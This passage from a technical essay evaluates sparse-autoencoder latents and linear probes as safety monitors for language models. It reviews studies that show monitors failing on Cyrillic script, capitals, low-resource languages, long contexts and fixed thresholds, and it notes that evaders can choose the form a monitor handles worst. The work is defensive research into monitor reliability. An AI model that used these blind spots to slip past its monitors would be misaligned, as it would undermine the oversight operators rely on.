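All of these methods depend on a choice of which differences to ignore. Ahtesham and Zhong count turning a sentence into a question or a command as rewording, but count a change of intent as a change of meaning. Yet changing "You could delete the files" to "Delete the files" also changes what the speaker wants. In chunk-level SAEs, the choice follows from the structure of documents, so a shared alphabet is kept and a change of wording is treated as noise. Neither choice is wrong in itself, but a label such as "semantic latent" doesn't show which one was made, so anyone who publishes such a dictionary should also publish the pairs that defined it.

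An invariant encoder can also merge representations that the model keeps separate. Suppose the model represents "dog" and "DOG" by orthogonal unit directions $a$ and $b$. An encoder with weights $a + b$ has the value 1 on both, and with a decoder direction of $a$, the canonical loss is zero. The resulting latent looks like a single concept of a dog, but it is shared because of the training pairs. A shared latent is good evidence about the model only if the SAE had no incentive to share it. With an invariant dictionary, the evidence has to come from the activations, for example from a probe trained on lowercase text that also works on capitals.

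The reverse problem is that an invariant code can hide a difference that the model uses, such as the cause of a wrong answer that it gives only when the question is in capitals. The matrix in an equivariant SAE restores only the regular part of the change. The remainder is

$$r = \psi(gx) - M D(E(\psi(gx))),$$

and a researcher can test whether it matters by running the model with and without it. If the wrong answer disappears along with $r$, the cause lies outside the dictionary.

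Another option is to train an ordinary SAE and remove surface information afterwards. *LANGSAE Editing* (2026) does this for multilingual search. It trains an SAE on vectors that each represent a whole text, finds the latents associated with particular languages, and removes their contribution before comparing texts. The original sparse code remains available when the language is needed. But this works only if language has its own latents, and the sparsity penalty often leads latents to combine surface form with meaning.

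### Testing on transformations left out of training

A dictionary that has learned from capitals will naturally do well on capitals. To find out whether it has learned to ignore surface form more generally, we need changes that it never met in training. Ahtesham and Zhong come closest to this. They retrained their atoms without two of the eight rewording styles and then tested on those two. These are the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B:

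| Styles left out | Ratio on styles used in training | Ratio on styles left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question, passive | 2.63 | 3.32 |
| Casual, technical | 2.80 | 2.37 |
| Simplified, verbose | 3.01 | 1.88 |

The ratio stayed above 1 in every model, which is encouraging, but the first row shows why it needs a baseline. Atoms are unlikely to work better on unfamiliar styles than on familiar ones, so the questions and passives in the test were probably easier. Scoring random directions on the same styles would have shown how much easier. In a separate test with 210 pairs of lightly edited texts, random directions had a ratio of 1.54 in Mistral, not far below the atoms' 1.68.

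Changing the source of the rewordings had an even larger effect. Atoms for Gemma 2 9B trained on rewordings by Qwen2.5 had a ratio of 8.94 on further rewordings by Qwen2.5, but 2.79 on rewordings by Mistral. The first ratio alone greatly overstates how well the atoms handle rewording in general. Equivariant SAEs haven't been tested this way, because the image experiments used the same rotations and flips for training and scoring.

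For casing and spelling, a fair test would hold out several things separately:

| Held out | Training example | Test example | What a failure would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | "dog" and "DOG" | "horse" and "HORSE" | The SAE has memorized pairs |
| Kind of change | Full capitals, title case | "hOrSe", a typo, an unusual tokenization | It ignores only the forms it has seen |
| Source of rewordings | One language model | Another model, or people | It has learned one writer's habits |
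| Exceptions | None | "us" and "US" in clear contexts | It merges different meanings |

The comparison should include an ordinary SAE with the same width and number of active latents, trained on the same mixture of original and altered texts. Otherwise, a gain might come from the extra capitals in the training data rather than the new loss. Each kind of change also needs its own baseline of unrelated texts, as in the Serbian experiment. Settings should be chosen on a third set of texts, separate from those used for training and scoring. Ahtesham and Zhong chose which stage of training to report using the same variants they then scored it on, which may have raised their main results slightly.

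The test should also report reconstruction error on ordinary text and how the model behaves when run on the reconstructions. If overlap rises on "hOrSe" while "horse" and "house" stay distinct and the model behaves as before, the training has worked. If overlap rises only on full capitals, it is easier to keep the ordinary SAE and sum its "dog" and "DOG" latents.

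## What this means for monitoring safety-relevant concepts

A monitor is a program that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raises an alarm when it detects something its operators care about, such as deception or a request for help with a weapon. If the monitor uses SAE latents, whether it detects a concept written in capitals or another script depends on the dictionary and on how the monitor turns latents into an alarm.

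### How a monitor uses latents

The simplest monitor uses one latent and a threshold. It raises an alarm if the latent's value $z_i$ is above $\tau$. This is easy to explain to a reviewer, but the monitor inherits every gap in that latent. Other monitors combine a handful of latents, or give a weight to every latent in the dictionary, and raise an alarm when the total score is high enough:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i > \tau.$$

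Logistic regression can fit the weight on each latent from labelled examples. The monitor also has to reduce each latent's values across a text's tokens to one number. It can use the value at the last token, the average, or the highest value, which is called max-pooling. Max-pooling can catch a brief mention in a long document, but it also gives each latent more chances to cause a false alarm.

A weighted monitor can cover a concept that is split over several latents, just as the probes combine latents for "dog" and "DOG". It can only do this if its labelled examples include every surface form of the concept.

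### Worst-form recall

Suppose an operator tests a latent labelled "deception" on 1,000 deceptive passages, with each written form as common as it is in ordinary traffic. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Written form | Passages | Detected | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, ordinary casing | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| English, all capitals | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Serbian, Latin letters | 20 | 14 | 70% |
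| Serbian, Cyrillic letters | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All passages | 1,000 | 926 | 92.6% |

The latent's average recall is high, at 92.6%, even though it misses every passage in Cyrillic. Detecting all of those passages would raise the average by only two points.

Worst-form recall is the lowest recall over the tested versions of the same content. If $R_g$ is the share of passages that the monitor detects in form $g$, then

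$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_g R_g,$$

which is zero in the example. The test should put the same passages into every form, so that a low score can't come from one form having harder passages. It should also use the threshold that the operator will use in practice, and report false alarms for each form, since a monitor that always raises an alarm has perfect recall.

The lowest measured recall across surface forms is sensitive to chance. If 20 forms all have a true recall of 90% and each is tested on 50 passages, the lowest measured recall will typically be around 82%, assuming that misses in different forms are independent. Retesting the worst form on new passages corrects for this. With a small sample, even a monitor that detects none of 20 passages could have a true recall of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

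People who want to avoid detection can choose the form that a monitor handles worst, so average recall on ordinary text may overstate the protection the monitor gives. Even worst-form recall doesn't show whether the monitor misses the same passages in every form. Two forms could each have a recall of 90% while the monitor detects only 80% of passages in both forms. An operator who needs consistent verdicts should also report the share of passages detected in every form.

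### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

An early test of latents as a monitor gave encouraging results on unfamiliar forms. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons, using either SAE latents from the middle of a model or the raw activations. The training prompts were synthetic, and the SAEs' training data included extra biology text.

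One test set contained prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64. The latent classifier reached a ROC AUC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for raw activations, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

The researchers also give an example of a harmless question written in shorthand, which begins "Wat r da long-term complicatns aftr recoverin frm neumonia?" The raw-activation classifier classified this version and the normally spelled one differently, while the latent classifier classified both as harmless. This is only one example, and it involves a false alarm rather than a missed danger. The AUC of 0.96 combines all the languages and encodings, so it can't show whether the classifier failed on one of them.

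Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and latents didn't always have the advantage. On a set labelled "human", raw activations did slightly better than latents from a larger SAE. Both classifiers had also learned a surface cue. One latent was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, and counted strongly towards "harmless" because these appeared mostly in harmless training prompts. This flaw was easy to find by inspecting the latents, but training a classifier on them hadn't prevented it.

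### Negative results from 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected a few good latents to work better on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, which can use any pattern in the activations. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on prompts with harmful intent, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The test had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from different sources.

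Some test prompts included extra instructions that made a harmful request look innocent. Others contained harmful text but asked only for a harmless operation on it, such as converting it to capitals. Alarming words could appear in both kinds of prompt, so the monitor had to judge what the user wanted.

The linear probe was nearly perfect on the new data. The best single latents did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Combinations of at least five latents almost matched the linear probe on familiar data but transferred less well to the new data. A probe on the SAE's reconstructions was also slightly worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information.

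In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved the final result when validation data decided which method to use. On average it didn't, whether the training data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, SAE probes had no advantage with noisy labels either.

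One study changed the test data for eight datasets by translating it, altering names, or using harder examples. SAE probes often transferred worse than logistic regression on raw activations. For the task of recognising sentences that contain the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the phrase itself was translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. Its label was "mentions of living rooms", so someone who relied on the label would expect it to work in both languages.

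Sam Marks, commenting on the DeepMind results, argued that such experiments don't test how well SAEs decompose activations. Even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers, because there is no strong reason to expect a classifier built from a few concepts to transfer better than a linear probe. A DeepMind researcher replied that detecting harmful intent is important, and that a clear gap still counts against SAEs. The reply is more relevant to choosing a monitor, while Marks's point matters more to researchers who want to use latents for explanation.

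### Why the results differ

Part of Anthropic's advantage may come from a weak comparison. For max-pooling, Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each latent over the prompt, and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations. This makes sense for latents, which are supposed to have individual meanings, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly for raw coordinates. They repeated the comparison on 60 datasets with different ways of combining tokens:

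- Max-pooled SAE probes beat ordinary probes on the last token in 19.6% of cases.
- When the ordinary methods also included probes that learn which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

The tasks also differed. Bioweapons prompts share a subject, so latents for pathogens or aerosols may activate on them in several languages. Harmful intent can involve any subject, and the SAE may have no latent that matches it. Smith and colleagues also consider that the model itself may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, and that the linear probe may combine many concepts.

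Latents can fail on new surface forms because they have split by casing. Suppose the model represents "DOG" as the dog direction plus a capitals direction. A linear probe trained only on lowercase text can then work on both casings, but a "dog" latent that has split by casing is inactive on "DOG", so a monitor built on it fails even though the activation still contains the dog direction. Real activations are less tidy, but an SAE can in this way make transfer to a new form harder than it was in the raw activations.

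SAE probes have done better elsewhere. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages. The probes were trained on synthetic text and were then used on real messages, where SAE probes recovered more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did. The advantage of SAE probes was larger on real messages than on synthetic data.

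Goodfire suggests several reasons for this. Its task required a decision about each token, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Its dictionary had only 32,768 latents, eight times the number of activation dimensions, which may have limited splitting. The messages also included Japanese, which the underlying Llama model doesn't officially support. When each language was tested separately on data like the training data, SAE probes did better in Japanese but not in English. The Japanese test used a different version of the model and a different SAE, so the difference can't be attributed to language alone.

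Goodfire sells interpretability tools and ran the evaluation itself with Rakuten, so an outside replication would be valuable. A small text classifier the researchers fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure of recall and beat them on the other. These studies don't support a general rule that latents transfer better or worse. They do show that readable labels aren't enough for an operator to predict whether latents will transfer better.

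### Surface cues in ordinary probes

Linear probes can also rely on how a prompt is written. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear probes on the last token's activation to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets, depending on the model and training data.

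To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". They then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the typical style of the malicious dataset. These are the classifiers' accuracies for two of the datasets:

| Model and dataset | Original, harmful | Same structure, harmless | Paraphrased, harmless |
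| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |

The prompts in the middle column are harmless, but the classifiers flagged roughly three quarters or more of them. Changing only the style removed most of these errors. The classifiers also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80% of safe questions such as how to kill a Python process.

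A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original task, so the training data could be separated without understanding harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were at least 96.5% accurate, so the probes had failed to pick up an ability that the models had.

DeepMind's nearly perfect linear probe was trained on different data, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with it. Smith and colleagues had used latents to discover that only their harmless prompts included questions, and then normalised the formatting. They also trained on harmless prompts that looked harmful. A probe can therefore learn more than surface cues if those cues don't predict the label. The tests by Wang and colleagues were in English and don't show how much casing or script affects such probes.

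*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) finds the same problem in AI agents. It tests probes meant to detect instructions hidden in material an agent reads. For each formatted attack, the researchers made a harmless twin with the same position and surrounding text but no hidden instruction. A standard probe flagged 70 to 80% of these twins. The researchers propose adding such twins to the training data so that probes can't rely on position and formatting.

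### Monitors in current use

Companies already use probes on live systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. This overall rate doesn't show whether the system flags exchanges in some languages or formats more often than in others.

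Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report results for different kinds of input. The table shows recall, calculated from their miss rates:

| Monitor | Short requests | Conversations with several turns | Long contexts | Weighted error, all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
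| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 86% | 37% | 1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 90% | 64% | 12% | 3.5% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 91% | 74% | 97% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 91% | 86% | 94% | 2.0% |

The attention probe missed 88% of harmful requests in long contexts, yet its overall error was only 3.5%. The overall figure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, which is reasonable for a product with many harmless users but hides the probe's near-total failure on long contexts. The columns use different requests, so their minimum isn't strictly worst-form recall, but a low minimum is still a sign of the same problem.

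The averaged probe misses short requests in long inputs because they contribute very little to an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead uses the highest score in any window of ten tokens. Training an attention probe on long contexts also worked, reducing its misses there to about 1%, but took 22 times as much compute. A better way of combining tokens achieved nearly the same result without the extra compute.

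The nine test sets separate inputs by length, number of turns and type of request, but not by language, script or casing. Kramár and colleagues describe separate monitors as standard for frontier models and cite system cards, the documents in which companies report a new model's safety tests. These monitors could be easier to judge if system cards gave recall and false alarms for each language and format.

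Both the Anthropic and Google systems use activations directly. The clearest production use of SAE latents is Rakuten's, which Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs to guard an enterprise language model. The system detects personal information, a more concrete target than deception, so its success doesn't show that a deception latent would be reliable.

### Languages and fixed thresholds

A monitor that applies one threshold to every language can miss all the harmful prompts in some languages, even if it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones within each language. Suppose harmful prompts score 8 in one language and 4 in another, while harmless prompts score 2 and 1. AUC is perfect in both languages, but with a threshold of 5, recall is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

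Real probes show signs of this problem. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested 23 languages and found that harmful prompts could be distinguished from harmless ones in all of them, with an AUC above 0.85 in most. But the activations moved less far along the harmfulness direction in languages with little training data, so a threshold set in English could be too high for those languages. Setting the threshold separately for each language may help if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones reliably.

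Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, question whether the ranking really is good. They trained probes on English activations and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In one experiment, the harmless prompts were clearly different from the harmful ones. In the other, they came from XSTest, a collection in which safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B:

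| Language | Clearly different prompts | Similar prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With similar prompts, the probe's ranking in Amharic was barely better than chance, which changing the threshold can't fix. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave much the same results.

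Bad translations could explain some of the decline. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar translation-quality scores, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is evidence against bad translation as the explanation, but the quality score measures character overlap across the whole prompt. In XSTest, a single word can decide whether a request is harmful, and losing that word in translation would barely affect the score.

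Tokenization may also contribute. Qwen's tokenizer uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and languages with more tokens per word tended to show larger declines. Hindi used slightly more tokens than Amharic but showed a much smaller decline, so the number of tokens alone doesn't explain the results. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training data in each language.

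Adding languages to the training set doesn't always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained probes for harmful prompts on ten languages instead of English alone, with 6,000 examples per language. On a multilingual test, average AUC over four model families fell by 0.006. It rose by 0.033 in Mistral and fell in the other three.

A threshold can also fail to carry over between two collections of English prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts in another collection, because the second collection received lower scores. A monitor's catch rate on one collection is therefore weak evidence of its catch rate on another at the same threshold.

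### Building and checking a monitor

To monitor a concept with latents, an operator should start with passages that express it and rewrite each one in every form the monitor needs to handle. The passages should vary in wording, because rare latents often miss paraphrases. Comparing the latents active on each version can reveal duplicates, such as one for English and one for French. The monitor can then raise an alarm when any of these latents passes its own threshold, or when their sum passes a threshold. Summing works better when several latents are weakly active, which can happen with partial absorption, but their values need to be on a comparable scale.

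Each added latent can also raise new false alarms. If one latent gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless texts, ten such latents could do so on up to 1%. The operator therefore has to set thresholds for the combined monitor and check it on harmless texts in every form, including close counterparts of the harmful texts. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), for example, uses pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar structure, only one of which is harmful.

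Combining latents won't help if the dictionary has no suitable latent for a form. A linear probe on raw activations might still detect the concept, so every test should include one, trained on the same examples and with an equally good way of combining tokens. The test should also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. If a classifier based on word counts does as well as the probe, the test hasn't shown that access to the model's activations adds anything.

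Monitors can also be compared with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. At those thresholds, the monitors caught no more harmful prompts than the model refused. Without this matching, a monitor could look better just because it flags more prompts.

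An operator can also check for unstable classifications before using the monitor. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers for harmful prompts on the SAE latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then varied the prompts' context and format without retraining the classifiers. Among prompts classified correctly in their original form, they tried to predict which would be misclassified in at least two of ten further versions. The original score's distance from the threshold predicted this with an AUC of 0.863 for Gemma and 0.901 for Llama. Averaging the distance over five reformatted versions raised the AUC to 0.965 and 0.964.

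Running a monitor on a few versions of each test prompt can identify many unreliable verdicts. Inspecting only the latents with the largest weights is less useful, because a latent's effect on the score also depends on how much its value changes. In Gemma, latents that changed repeatedly with the format had an average effect on the score of 0.240, compared with 0.022 for other latents with similar weights.

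Finally, operators should not treat an inactive latent as proof that a concept is absent. In the invented example, suppose that 1% of texts are deceptive and the latent never gives a false alarm. If the latent is inactive on an English text in ordinary casing, the probability of deception falls from 1% to about 0.04%, because the latent detects 96% of deceptive texts of that kind. If it is inactive on a Cyrillic text, the probability stays at 1%, because the latent is inactive on Cyrillic texts whether or not they are deceptive.
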